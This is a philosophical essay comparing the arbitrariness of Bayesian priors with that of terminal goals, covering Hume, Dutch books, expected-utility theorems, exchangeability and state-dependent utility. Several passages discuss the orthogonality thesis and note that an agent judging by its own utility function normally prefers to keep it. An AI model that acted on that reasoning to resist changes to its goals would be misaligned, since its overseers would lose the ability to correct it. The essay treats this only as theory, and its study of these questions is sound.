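# Arbitrary Bayesian priors and arbitrary terminal goals: how far the parallel holds

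## Priors, goals and the question of the parallel

Bayesian epistemology is the theory of how strongly people should believe things and how they should revise those beliefs when they get new evidence. Decision theory is the theory of how people should choose, given what they believe and want. Both theories have rules for getting from a starting point to a result, and in both the starting point is harder to defend than the rules. For beliefs, the starting point is the prior, a person's degrees of belief before seeing the evidence. For choices, it is the person's terminal goals, the things they value for their own sake.

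Many philosophers and economists hold that no argument could show a terminal goal to be mistaken, as long as the person's goals are consistent with each other. Fewer people are comfortable with the same view of priors. A man whose only aim is to count grains of sand seems odd, while a man who takes the sun's having always risen as evidence that it won't rise tomorrow seems wrong. Yet the formal theory treats the two men much alike, and some economists have asked why their discipline accepted utilities, but not probabilities, as personal.

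### Credences and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Most Bayesians hold that credences should obey the axioms of probability, a norm that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls probabilism. Under these axioms, no credence may be negative. The credences in a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities must sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true. Credences that meet these conditions are called coherent.

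Another norm, conditionalization, governs change. A person who learns some evidence E lowers the credence of every possibility incompatible with E to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. The surviving possibilities keep their old ratios: if one was twice as credible as another before, it still is. The new credence in a hypothesis H, called the posterior, therefore equals the old credence in H conditional on E, and Bayes' rule gives its value:

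P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior. P(E | H) is the likelihood, or how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is how probable the evidence is overall, taking every hypothesis into account.

Suppose an urn's balls are either 75% white and 25% black, or 25% white and 75% black. Ann thinks the two cases are equally likely, so her prior for the mostly white urn is 0.5. She draws a white ball. The likelihood of this is 0.75 if the urn is mostly white and 0.25 if it is mostly black, so its overall probability is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5. Her posterior is 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75. Ben sees the same draw and accepts the same likelihoods, but his prior for the mostly white urn was 0.1. For him, the overall probability of a white ball was 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.3, so his posterior is 0.075 / 0.3 = 0.25. The draw tripled the odds of a mostly white urn for both of them.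 Neither has broken a rule of probability, yet Ann now thinks the urn is probably mostly white and Ben thinks it probably isn't.

Ben may have reasons for his 0.1. Perhaps he has seen other urns from the same shop, in which case his prior is the posterior from that earlier evidence, and we can ask what he believed before he saw it. If we keep asking, we reach an initial prior, the credences an agent has before any evidence. This is an idealization, since no human has ever been in that position. The question of arbitrariness is still about the initial prior, because evidence can at least partly explain every later prior but not the initial one.

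### Utilities and terminal goals

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how strongly an agent prefers them. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the act will lead to it. According to the standard theory, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

Suppose someone is choosing between an outdoor concert and a film. The concert has a utility of 10 if the weather stays dry and 0 if it rains, while the film has a utility of 6 either way. With a credence of 0.3 in rain, the concert's expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the concert is the better choice. A gloomier forecast could reverse the choice by raising the credence in rain to 0.5, which would lower the concert's expected utility to 5. A change of taste could also reverse it by raising the film's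 utility to 8.

People want most things for the sake of something else. The value of such an instrumental goal to the agent depends on beliefs about what it will bring about. Someone who takes a medicine to cure a headache will lose interest in it on learning that it doesn't work. A terminal goal's value doesn't depend on what it will bring about, so the question of arbitrariness applies only to terminal goals, just as it applies only to the initial prior in the case of belief.

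### Hume on ends and on induction

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that reason does not choose our ends and "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He held that reasoning either works out relations among ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects, and that neither can move anyone to act on its own. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. Learning that one thing causes another would make no difference to someone who was indifferent to both. Hume inferred that reason cannot oppose a desire either, since only a contrary impulse could do that.

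Hume's further argument matters more for the comparison with belief. A belief represents the world as being a certain way, so it can fail to match the world. Hume thought that passions, unlike beliefs, don't represent anything. A man's anger no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. If a passion doesn't represent anything, it can't misrepresent anything, and so it can't contradict truth or reason.

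Hume did allow that we can call a passion unreasonable when it rests on belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. In both cases he put the fault in the judgment, and he thought the desire would give way as soon as the person saw the mistake, just as a longing for a fruit stops when one learns that it tastes bad. When a passion involves neither mistake, "the understanding can neither justify nor condemn it". He therefore wrote, in his best-known examples, that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger, or to prefer a lesser good to one that one admits is greater.

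In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), Hume restated a doubt about belief that he had already raised in the *Treatise*. Bread has nourished people in the past, and Hume asked why anyone should expect the next loaf to do the same. The inference seems to need the assumption that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones, which Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls the Uniformity Principle. Hume recognized two kinds of argument that might support this assumption. A demonstration would have to show that denying it is a contradiction, but it isn't, because anyone can conceive of trees that flourish in December and decay in June. An argument from experience would be circular, because it would already assume that the future will be like the past. Hume also observed that people draw from a hundred similar cases a conclusion that they would not draw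 from one, although none of the hundred differs from that one, and he could find no reasoning that explains the step.

Hume did not recommend giving up induction. He wrote that only a fool or a madman would dispute the authority of experience. He attributed inductive inference to custom, and in a passage that Henderson quotes, he compared expecting heat from a flame to loving a benefactor, calling both natural instincts that no reasoning can produce or prevent. He said something similar about ends, listing benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children among the instincts of human nature. So the parallel is to some extent Hume's own, since in both cases human nature supplies what argument cannot. However, the argument about representation applies only to ends, because on his account a passion cannot be false in the way that an expectation about the next loaf can.

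Scholars disagree about how sceptical Hume meant to be. De Canson (2025) explains in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem* that some read him as a kind of psychologist who wanted to know which faculty of the mind performs inductive inferences, while others think he was asking whether anything justifies the resulting beliefs. The comparison with terminal goals needs the question about justification, whether or not Hume asked it.

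### Two doubts about a starting point

In decision theory, Hume's doubt about ends becomes a claim about the utility function. The two mistakes he recognized, believing in things that do not exist and misjudging means, are both mistakes in the credences used to calculate expected utility. An agent could correct every such mistake and keep the same utilities. Someone who preferred the world's destruction to a scratched finger could still calculate accurately how to destroy the world. Modern theory is stricter than Hume in one respect, since coherence theorems rule out some combinations of preferences, but they restrict only how preferences fit together.

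The doubt about induction becomes a claim about the initial prior. Bayes' rule is a mathematical rule for learning from experience, but it does not answer Hume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why with the case of a researcher who has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Probabilism and conditionalization do not settle whether the researcher should become more confident that the next raven will be black. A simpler example, with two draws from an urn of unknown contents, shows the reason. Each column below is a coherent prior over the possible results.

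| First and second ball | Inductive prior | Flat prior | Counterinductive prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| white, white | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| white, black | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| black, white | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| black, black | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Credence that the second is white, before any draw | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same credence after a white first ball | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

All three columns start with a credence of 0.5 that the second ball will be white. After a white first ball, conditionalization removes the two rows that begin with black and rescales the others, and this arithmetic is equally correct in every column. In the inductive column the credence rises to 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. In the flat column it stays at 0.5. In the last column it falls to 0.2. That prior is counterinductive because seeing something happen lowers the credence that it will happen next time.

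Bayesians disagree about such cases. Subjective Bayesians permit every coherent prior, including the counterinductive one. Objective Bayesians want a further norm, often the Principle of Indifference, which requires equal credences in the possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some. The resulting prior depends on which possibilities get equal credence. Equal credences in every sequence of colours give the flat prior, on which nobody ever learns anything from a draw. Equal credences in every proportion of white balls in the urn give a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made famous. After n white balls in N draws, the credence that the next is white is (n + 1) / (N + 2), so 90 white balls in 100 draws give 91/102, or about 0.89. Henderson reports that critics have long objected to the principle because different ways of dividing up the alternatives yield conflicting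 probabilities.

Even people who agree that seeing white balls should make them more confident that the next ball is white can learn at very different speeds. In a family of rules that Henderson takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, a constant k sets how much the starting point counts. With two colours, the credence that the next ball is white after n white balls in N draws is (n + k) / (N + 2k). After a hundred white balls in a row, that credence is 0.99 if k is 1 and about 0.52 if k is 1,000. Henderson suggests that an empirical assumption may enter inductive inference through the choice of a prior, in which case Bayes' rule would have moved Hume's problem to that choice without solving it.

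Some Bayesians think that is enough of a solution. The philosopher Colin Howson compared priors to the premises of a deduction. Logic shows whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and nobody considers it a flaw that logic doesn't supply them. The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, who laid the foundations of the subjective theory in the 1920s, was less satisfied. He agreed that the laws of probability are laws of consistency, but held that posteriors are justified only if the priors are, and he called the question whether priors are justified meaningless. His position is close to Hume's view that the understanding can neither justify nor condemn passions.

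De Canson argues that Howson's position is unstable. Conditionalizing means keeping as much of one's earlier outlook as the new evidence permits, and it is hard to see why anybody should do that if the earlier outlook had no standing. This is a good objection to treating conditionalization as an instruction about which posterior to adopt. It has less force against the weaker claim that a person should not combine a given prior and evidence with a posterior other than the one conditionalization gives, because the person could also meet that requirement by giving up the prior. A similar worry arises about goals, since it is hard to see why anybody should take the means to a goal that has nothing to be said for it.

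### Why it matters, and three questions

People care whether rationality constrains goals partly because of work on artificial intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Yudkowsky points out in *Orthogonality Thesis* that, if the thesis is true, people who build an AI with bad goals cannot count on its intelligence to improve those goals. A matching thesis about priors would be harder to state, because prediction is part of what Bostrom means by intelligence and a counterinductive agent in a regular world would predict badly.

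Whether beliefs are as unconstrained as goals depends on three questions. One is whether coherence constrains both to the same degree. The counterinductive prior is coherent, and a coherent set of preferences can include preferring the end of the world to a scratched finger. These examples do not show that the axioms for belief and for preference permit equally much, or that coherence is the only standard that applies.

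Another question is whether evidence removes the arbitrariness of priors but not that of terminal goals. Ann and Ben ended up on opposite sides after one ball, but they had moved in the same direction, and further draws might bring them together. Bayesians say that priors "wash out" when their influence shrinks as shared evidence accumulates. If this happened reliably, arbitrary priors would matter mostly at the start of inquiry. Experience also changes what people want. In Hume's example of the fruit, it does so by correcting a belief, but a terminal goal does not rest on a belief in that way.

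A preference for simplicity might constrain both priors and goals. A simplicity prior gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some coherent priors do this and others do not. If rationality requires a preference for simple hypotheses, then, the requirement must come from something other than coherence, and it might also extend to goals. In an example that Bostrom discusses, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a hedonist who cares about the quality of all his future experiences except those that fall on a Tuesday, and who would accept great suffering on a Tuesday to avoid the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but observes that such a man could be extremely good at getting what he wants.

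## What coherence fixes and what it leaves open

Coherence rules out some beliefs. The usual way to show this is with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person finds acceptable one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, Easwaran and Stern imagine a conversation in 2018 about a Mars rover due to launch in 2020. One friend is 40% confident that the rover will launch and 60% confident that it will land on Mars. These credences are incoherent because the rover can't land without launching.

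Suppose his credences set his prices. He will sell a ticket that pays $100 if the rover launches for any price above $40, and he will pay up to $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the rover lands. A bookmaker buys a launch ticket from him for $45 and sells him a landing ticket for $55.

| What happens | On the launch ticket he sold | On the landing ticket he bought | His total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rover launches and lands | −$55 | +$45 | −$10 |
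| It launches but doesn't land | −$55 | −$55 | −$110 |
| It never launches | +$45 | −$55 | −$10 |

Both trades looked profitable to him, yet he loses at least $10 in every case. He could have worked this out beforehand without knowing anything about rockets.

Similar traps exist for anyone whose credences violate any of the probability axioms. A coherent person is safe from all of them. The expected value of a package of bets, calculated from that person's credences, is the sum of the expected values of the individual bets. If each bet is acceptable, that sum is zero or more. A package that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected value, so acceptable bets can't add up to a sure loss.

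Ramsey made this argument in the 1920s. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached it independently and published it first, and in *La prévision*, de Finetti (1937) built a theory of prediction on it. The argument does little to show which coherent credences to have. Of two other people in the conversation about the rover, one gives it a 40% chance of launching and a 30% chance of landing, and the other says 90% and 60%. They disagree widely, but no bookmaker can offer either of them a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

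### Utilities from choices between lotteries

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known result about preferences in 1947. Their theorem has four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which give outcomes with known probabilities. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or to be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z. Independence requires that an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the lottery is the same. Continuity excludes outcomes so good or so bad that no change in probability could compensate for them. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers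 the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Suppose someone prefers a holiday in the mountains to one at the seaside, and either to a week at home. Let the mountains have a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. Given a choice between the seaside for certain and a lottery between the mountains and home, the person takes the lottery if the mountains are nearly certain and the seaside if home is nearly certain. Continuity, as the lecture notes at MIT OpenCourseWare formulate it, guarantees that both kinds of lottery exist, and at some probability between them the person doesn't mind which they get. If that probability is 0.7, the seaside has a utility of 0.7. Independence then allows the person to swap the seaside for its equivalent lottery wherever it appears. An even chance of the seaside or home is therefore as good as a 35% chance of the mountains and otherwise home, and the value of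 any lottery is linear in its probabilities.

The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. Adding a constant to all the utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, would not change a single choice. Utilities therefore form an interval scale (Wikipedia, *Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem*, 2010), like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The position of the seaside between the other two is a real fact about the person, but the axioms would equally allow 0.1, or a person who liked staying at home best.

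### Beliefs and utilities from the same preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. *On rereading Savage* (2021) contrasts this with the approach of the statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms for rational preference yield subjective probability and subjective utility together. Ramsey had already sketched a way to measure both. He looked for a proposition that a person cares nothing about in itself and is equally happy to bet on or against, gave it a credence of one half, and used it like a fair coin to measure utilities. He then used the utilities to measure the person's other credences.

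Savage began with an agent who ranks all acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. One of his axioms is the sure-thing principle. A businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the election, and would also buy it if he knew they would lose, should buy it without waiting for the result. More generally, when two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states should not affect the choice between them.

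Bets can then show which events the agent thinks more probable. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it snows must think rain more likely, provided that changing the prize would not change the choice and that the prize is worth the same in either weather. To get numbers, suppose the agent regards a thousand possible results of a random device as equally likely. If it prefers a bet on rain to a bet on any 612 of those results, but prefers a bet on any 613 of them to a bet on rain, its credence in rain lies between 0.612 and 0.613. A device with more possible results would narrow the range further. Once every event has a probability, acts can be treated as lotteries, and reasoning like von Neumann and Morgenstern's supplies the utilities.

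*On rereading Savage* concludes that this approach justifies the use of subjective priors in Bayesian statistics. The justification permits statisticians whose preferences satisfy the axioms to use the priors those preferences imply, but it doesn't favour one statistician's prior over another's. Savage (1972) did not want the case for personal probability to rest on the postulates alone. In the preface to the Dover edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, he wrote that he would now add less formal arguments, each convincing in its own way. Still, the theorem is awkward for economists who accept personal utilities but balk at personal probabilities, because it derives both from the same choices and gives no reason to prefer particular values for either.

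### Counting the free numbers

A prior over n states consists of n numbers that sum to 1, so once n − 1 of them are in place the last one follows. A utility function over m outcomes has m numbers, but two of them only fix the zero and the unit, which leaves m − 2. With four states and five outcomes, then, the agent has three free numbers in the prior and three in the utility function. (Savage's own theorem needs infinitely many states. The finite count suits versions that let the agent use lotteries as well.)

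The difference of one comes from the zero point. A contradiction is at the bottom of everyone's credence scale, whereas no outcome has to be at the bottom of everyone's preferences. This holds whatever scale we choose for credences. Joyce points out in *Accuracy and Coherence* that assigning 1 to truths of logic and 0 to contradictions is a convention.

The count shows that coherence fails to single out a prior or a utility function in all but the smallest cases. Little else follows from it, because the totals depend on how finely we divide up states and outcomes. For example, someone who cares only about whether they survive distinguishes two outcomes and has no free utilities, apart from the choice of which outcome is better. The same person may distinguish millions of states, so by this measure their prior would be vastly more arbitrary than their goal.

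### Three red balls

Suppose someone draws three balls and all are red. The table gives the credence that the next ball will be red under three coherent priors. One follows Laplace's rule, one is flat over all sequences of colours, and one belongs to someone who knows that the urn began with five red and five black balls and that drawn balls are not put back.

| Red balls so far | Laplace's rule | Flat prior over sequences | Five red and five black, no replacement |
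|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4/9 |
| Two | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Three | 4/5 | 1/2 | 2/7 |

The last column is counterinductive but reasonable, because three of the five red balls are gone and two of the remaining seven are red. Whether a falling credence is sensible depends on what the person believes about the set-up, and coherence has no bearing on that belief.

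Coherence allows any number between 0 and 1 at every step. Before the first draw, a person needs one credence in red. Before the second they need two, one for each colour the first draw might produce, then four before the third and eight before the fourth. Multiplying these credences along each path gives the credence in each complete sequence, and the results always sum to 1. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 choices, which agrees with the earlier count, since four draws have sixteen possible sequences.

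So a person could reverse Laplace's rule and still be safe from any set of bets that guarantees a loss. After N draws of which b were black, their credence that the next is red would be (b + 1) / (N + 2). If every draw were red, that credence would be 1/5 after three in a row and 1/100 after ninety-eight, so each red would make them more confident that the next draw would be black.

De Finetti identified an assumption, exchangeability, that excludes this. A prior is exchangeable if the credence in a sequence depends only on how many balls of each colour it contains. Red-red-black, red-black-red and black-red-red must have the same credence, for example. Exchangeability cuts the number of free choices from 15 to 4 for four draws, and from 1,023 to 10 for ten draws. All three priors in the table are exchangeable. The upside-down rule isn't, because it gives red-red-black a credence of 1/8 and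 red-black-red a credence of 1/6.

The urn of ten balls is exchangeable and counterinductive, so exchangeability alone is not enough to rule out counterinduction. The sequence also has to be extendable to more draws. The two-draw counterinductive prior from the previous section, for example, gives two balls a credence of only 0.2 of matching in colour. If a third ball were added, exchangeability would require the same credence for each of the three pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs would be 0.6. But among any three balls of two colours, at least one pair matches, so the expected number must be at least 1. No exchangeable prior for three draws can therefore agree with this one on the first two.

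The longer the sequence, the less one red draw can lower a person's credence that the next will be red. If the person starts with a credence of 1/2 in red and has an exchangeable prior over N draws, seeing one red cannot lower that credence below 1/2 − 1/(2(N − 1)). The limit is 4/9 for ten draws, the same as for the urn, and about 0.4995 for a thousand. In an infinite sequence, the credence can't fall at all.

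De Finetti's representation theorem explains why. Anyone with an exchangeable prior over an infinite sequence has the same credences as someone who thinks the draws are independent, with a fixed but unknown chance θ of red, and who spreads credence over the possible values of θ. Their credence that the first ball is red is the average of θ, and their credence that the first two are both red is the average of θ². After one red, their credence in another is the average of θ² divided by the average of θ. Because a variance is never negative, this ratio is at least the average of θ. The same calculation applies after any series of draws, so a red ball never makes the next red less credible. For Laplace, who spread credence evenly over θ, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, and their ratio is the 2/3 in the table. Someone with the flat prior is in effect certain that θ is 1/2, so the draws never change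 their credence that the next ball is red.

This is an important result, but it doesn't answer Hume, because someone who judges that order doesn't matter in an endless series has already assumed that the unobserved draws are like the observed ones in a way that matters. That assumption is often false. For example, nobody should treat a year's daily temperatures as exchangeable. Rejecting exchangeability for the urn as well may be bad judgment, but it isn't incoherent.

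### Accuracy

Some philosophers dislike resting a theory of belief on gambling, since a person might have no interest in money or refuse to bet. Joyce instead defends coherence by appealing to accuracy. A credence is more accurate the higher it is in a truth or the lower it is in a falsehood, and a scoring rule penalizes it for its distance from the truth. Joyce calls a set of credences inadmissible if some alternative set has a penalty that is no higher in any possible world and lower in at least one. He considers credences irrational if they are inadmissible under the correct scoring rule.

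The simplest scoring rule adds up the squares of the errors. The friend who was 40% confident of a launch and 60% confident of a landing has a penalty of 0.52 if both happen, 0.52 if neither does, and 0.72 if the rover launches and doesn't land. Had he been 50% confident of each, his penalty would have been 0.50 in every case. He could therefore have known, before learning what happened to the rover, that his credences were further from the truth than they had to be.

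In 1998, Joyce argued that, on every reasonable measure of accuracy, for each incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is more accurate in every possible world, while no coherent set has such a rival. He later conceded that he had not justified all his conditions on a reasonable measure, and that they were stronger than he needed. The requirement that credences lie between 0 and 1 is easy to defend, because moving a credence towards that range from outside it brings it closer to the truth whatever happens. The requirement that credences add up takes more argument, and Joyce warns against simply assuming that estimates of truth-values add up, since this is equivalent to what he wants to prove.

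The accuracy argument leaves priors as open as the betting argument does, for a reason that lies in the scoring rules themselves. The usual rules are strictly proper, which means that every coherent set of credences has a lower expected penalty, by its own lights, than any other. Suppose a person's credence in red is p and they are considering what penalty they would expect from a credence of x. With squared errors, it is

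p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on x, so the expected penalty is smallest when x equals p. After three reds, a follower of Laplace has p = 4/5 and expects a penalty of 0.16 for themselves and about 0.42 for someone with a credence of 2/7. That person expects a penalty of about 0.20 for themselves and 0.47 for the follower of Laplace. Each can therefore correctly calculate that their own credence has the lower expected penalty.

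In much the same way, an agent that judges by its own utility function will normally prefer to keep it. If someone cares only about counting sand, adopting a different goal would normally mean less counted sand, which is worse by their current standards.

### What ties later credences to earlier ones

So far, coherence has constrained priors and utilities about equally. This changes when we consider how they change over time, because under conditionalization the prior and the evidence completely determine the posterior.

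There is a Dutch book for this too. Easwaran and Stern return to the person who is 40% confident that the rover will launch and 30% confident that it will land. This person will sell a ticket that pays $75 on launch for $30, and buy a ticket that pays $100 on landing for $30. Together the trades gain $25 if the rover launches and lands, lose $75 if it launches and doesn't land, and break even if it doesn't launch. That is the same as paying $75 for a $100 ticket on a landing, with a refund if there is no launch, so the person's credence in a landing given a launch is 75%. Suppose the rover launches and the person moves to 50% instead of 75%. They will now accept $50 for a ticket that costs them $100 if the rover lands. Combined with the earlier trades, this loses them $25 whether it lands or not. To profit even if there is no launch, the bookmaker adds a small side bet in advance that pays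 the person, say, $9 on launch and costs them $6 otherwise, which is fair at 40%. Easwaran and Stern add that there is a parallel accuracy argument against planning to update in any way other than moving to the conditional credence.

The philosopher David Christensen doubts that such arguments show anything about rationality. He imagines that he is 25% confident of rain while his wife is 50% confident. A bookmaker makes a bet with each of them. If it rains, the bookmaker collects $3 from him and pays her $2. If it doesn't, the bookmaker pays him $1 and collects $2 from her. The bookmaker gains a dollar from the couple either way. Nobody concludes that spouses must have the same credence in rain, so Christensen asks why a person's credences on Monday must fit with that person's credences on Tuesday. Easwaran and Stern accept that there is no general requirement to cohere. They think the pressure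 to do so arises where the parties share something they value and can coordinate in pursuing it, which is usually true of one person's successive selves but not of separate people.

That seems a fair answer, and it makes the tie between prior and posterior strong in ordinary cases, though not universal. Terminal goals have no similar tie. Conditionalization is a rule for revising credences in response to evidence, and the standard theory has no such rule for the utilities of final outcomes. A version of the argument can be applied to goals, but it gives at most a reason to keep one's utilities fixed. Suppose someone with a cup of tea pays a dollar to exchange it for coffee because they prefer coffee that day, then pays another dollar to change back the next day because their taste has changed. They end up with the tea and two dollars poorer.

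### Whether the theorems require coherence

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the claim that coherence theorems compel anyone to maximize expected utility. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems to show that an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but neither theorem involves exploitation. The Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses, but they constrain credences, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete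 and transitive preferences.

Coherence arguments are weakest on completeness. Suppose a person can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would settle the choice, so if it doesn't, they have a gap in their preferences. They could then swap the egg and a dollar for the album, swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley answers that nothing forces them to make the second swap. They can adopt a policy of never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down, which protects them from every trap of this kind. If their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the offers, the policy also never requires them to act against a preference.

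Defenders of the theorems can reply that the theorems were never meant to work alone, and that separate arguments about exploitation support the axioms. Thornley agrees that such arguments exist, but their premises can be disputed, so they are not theorems. A more serious reply is that his policy makes choices depend on the past. Two people with identical preferences, facing the same choice between the album and the egg, would have to treat it differently if they had declined different things earlier, and many decision theorists hold that only the options still open should count. Defenders can also argue that someone with gaps in their preferences resembles a committee whose members each have a veto, and that the members could all do better by striking deals in advance, which would gradually fill the gaps. This argument works only if the members can foresee the offers well enough and bind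 themselves to the deals.

Thornley seems to be right about the theorems, and the replies depend on whether completeness has enough support from elsewhere. The betting argument about belief has the same gap, because it assumes that a person has one price for each ticket. Someone who will buy a $100 rain ticket only below $30 and sell one only above $50 has no single credence in rain, and if all their limits fit together, no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from them. The count of n − 1 free numbers for beliefs and m − 2 for utilities was therefore a minimum, since without completeness a person need not settle on one set of numbers for either.

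### What the silence of the axioms shows

It doesn't follow from all this that priors and goals are both arbitrary, as a dispute about the orthogonality thesis shows. Yudkowsky distinguishes a strong form of the thesis, the view that creating an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than the difficulty of the goal itself would imply. At the other extreme is the diagonality thesis, the view that final goals converge as intelligence increases. Jessica Taylor, a researcher on the theory of AI, rejects both in favour of what she calls the obliqueness thesis, the view that goals neither vary independently of intelligence nor all converge as it increases.

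Bayesian theory leaves an agent's priors open, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves its utilities open. Some people think this supports orthogonality. In the discussion of Taylor's thesis, a reader objected that even if a rational agent's beliefs and values must fit a certain form, other things may still constrain them. Taylor replied that she too had been arguing against orthogonality, and that her argument against diagonality was that an agent bent on something like making paperclips seems possible and coherent. She also gives an example about beliefs, using logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. When no proof can settle a statement either way, the probability it assigns can end up almost anywhere, even in the limit of unlimited reasoning.

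The reader's objection is sound. A detective's theory can be consistent and still be bad, and its consistency would not be an adequate defense. But the objection is of little use until someone proposes a further constraint and gives a reason for it.

Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, proposes some norms for belief. He compares conditionalization to a seesaw, because constraining either the prior or the posterior also constrains the other, and he recommends starting with norms for posteriors and working back to the prior. One such norm, from the philosopher Abner Shimony, is that for every hypothesis an inquirer takes seriously, some possible evidence should raise its credence above one half.

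Laplace's rule fails this test for the hypothesis that every ball in an endless series is red. After three reds, the credence that the next M balls will all be red is 4 / (M + 4). This is 4/5 for one ball and 4/100 for ninety-six, and it approaches zero as M grows. The limit is also zero after a million reds, so credence in the hypothesis stays at zero however long the run. Yet the rule is coherent, and nobody could make a Dutch book against someone who followed it.

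As an alternative, Lin considers a stricter kind of coherence, which requires a credence above zero in everything the evidence allows. He finds this requirement too strong if credences are ordinary numbers, because it forbids spreading credence evenly over all the possible biases of a coin, as statisticians constantly do. He finds it too weak if credences can be infinitely small, because a hypothesis can then start so low that no amount of evidence raises it to one half. He argues for Shimony's norm from the purpose of inquiry, which is to find out which hypothesis is true. A similar constraint on terminal goals would need a different argument, because no rule like conditionalization lets a norm for later goals constrain the original ones.

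## Whether beliefs and values can be separated

We have assumed so far that an agent has a prior and a separate utility function, and that we can ask how arbitrary each one is. Savage derived both from the agent's preferences. But the same preferences fit many different pairs of prior and utility function, so something other than preferences must determine which pair describes the agent's beliefs and values.

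### Many priors for one set of choices

Suppose the person choosing between an outdoor concert and a film has a credence of 0.8 in dry weather. Another person thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, but everything matters 1.6 times as much to him if it is dry and 0.4 times as much if it rains.

| | Credence in dry weather | Concert, if dry and if wet | Film, if dry and if wet | Expected utility of the concert | Expected utility of the film |
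|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her | 0.8 | 10 and 0 | 6 and 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Him | 0.5 | 16 and 0 | 9.6 and 2.4 | 8 | 6 |

They both go to the concert, and they would agree about any other choice whose results depend on the weather. The factors 1.6 and 0.4 are 0.8/0.5 and 0.2/0.5. In general, we can replace a prior p with any prior p′ that is nowhere zero, provided we multiply the utilities in each state s by p(s)/p′(s). Every act keeps the same expected utility because p′(s) cancels. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, concludes that we cannot use observed choices to decide between infinitely many such pairs of priors and utilities.

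Watching the two of them learn doesn't separate their beliefs from their values. Her odds on dry weather are 4 to 1 and his are even, but dry weather matters four times as much to him as rain. Suppose they hear a forecast that is three times as likely when rain is coming as when it isn't. Her odds fall to 4 to 3 and his to 1 to 3. Multiplying his odds by his 4 to 1 stakes gives 4 to 3, the same as hers, so they still agree about every bet.

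The same confusion affects credences of zero. Someone who is certain it won't rain makes the same choices as someone who doesn't care what happens if it does. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes an expert on a country's politics who believes a certain candidate will win an election. She thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no prize would matter to her afterwards, so she won't bet on him at any price. Anyone who inferred her beliefs from her bets would conclude that she thinks he has no chance.

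### Savage's assumption

Savage excluded the man in the table by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, Karni (2008) objects that this is only a convention, because no choice could show that a prize someone gets in every state is equally good in every state. He had already argued in *Probabilities and Beliefs* (Karni, 1996) that probabilities derived from choices do not necessarily represent a person's beliefs.

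Savage's axioms can exclude only the kinds of state-dependence that affect choices, so they do not establish the assumption. They require a person to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and to prefer the same bets whatever the prize. These are conditions on preferences, and the two people in the table have the same preferences, so the axioms cannot exclude one person without the other.

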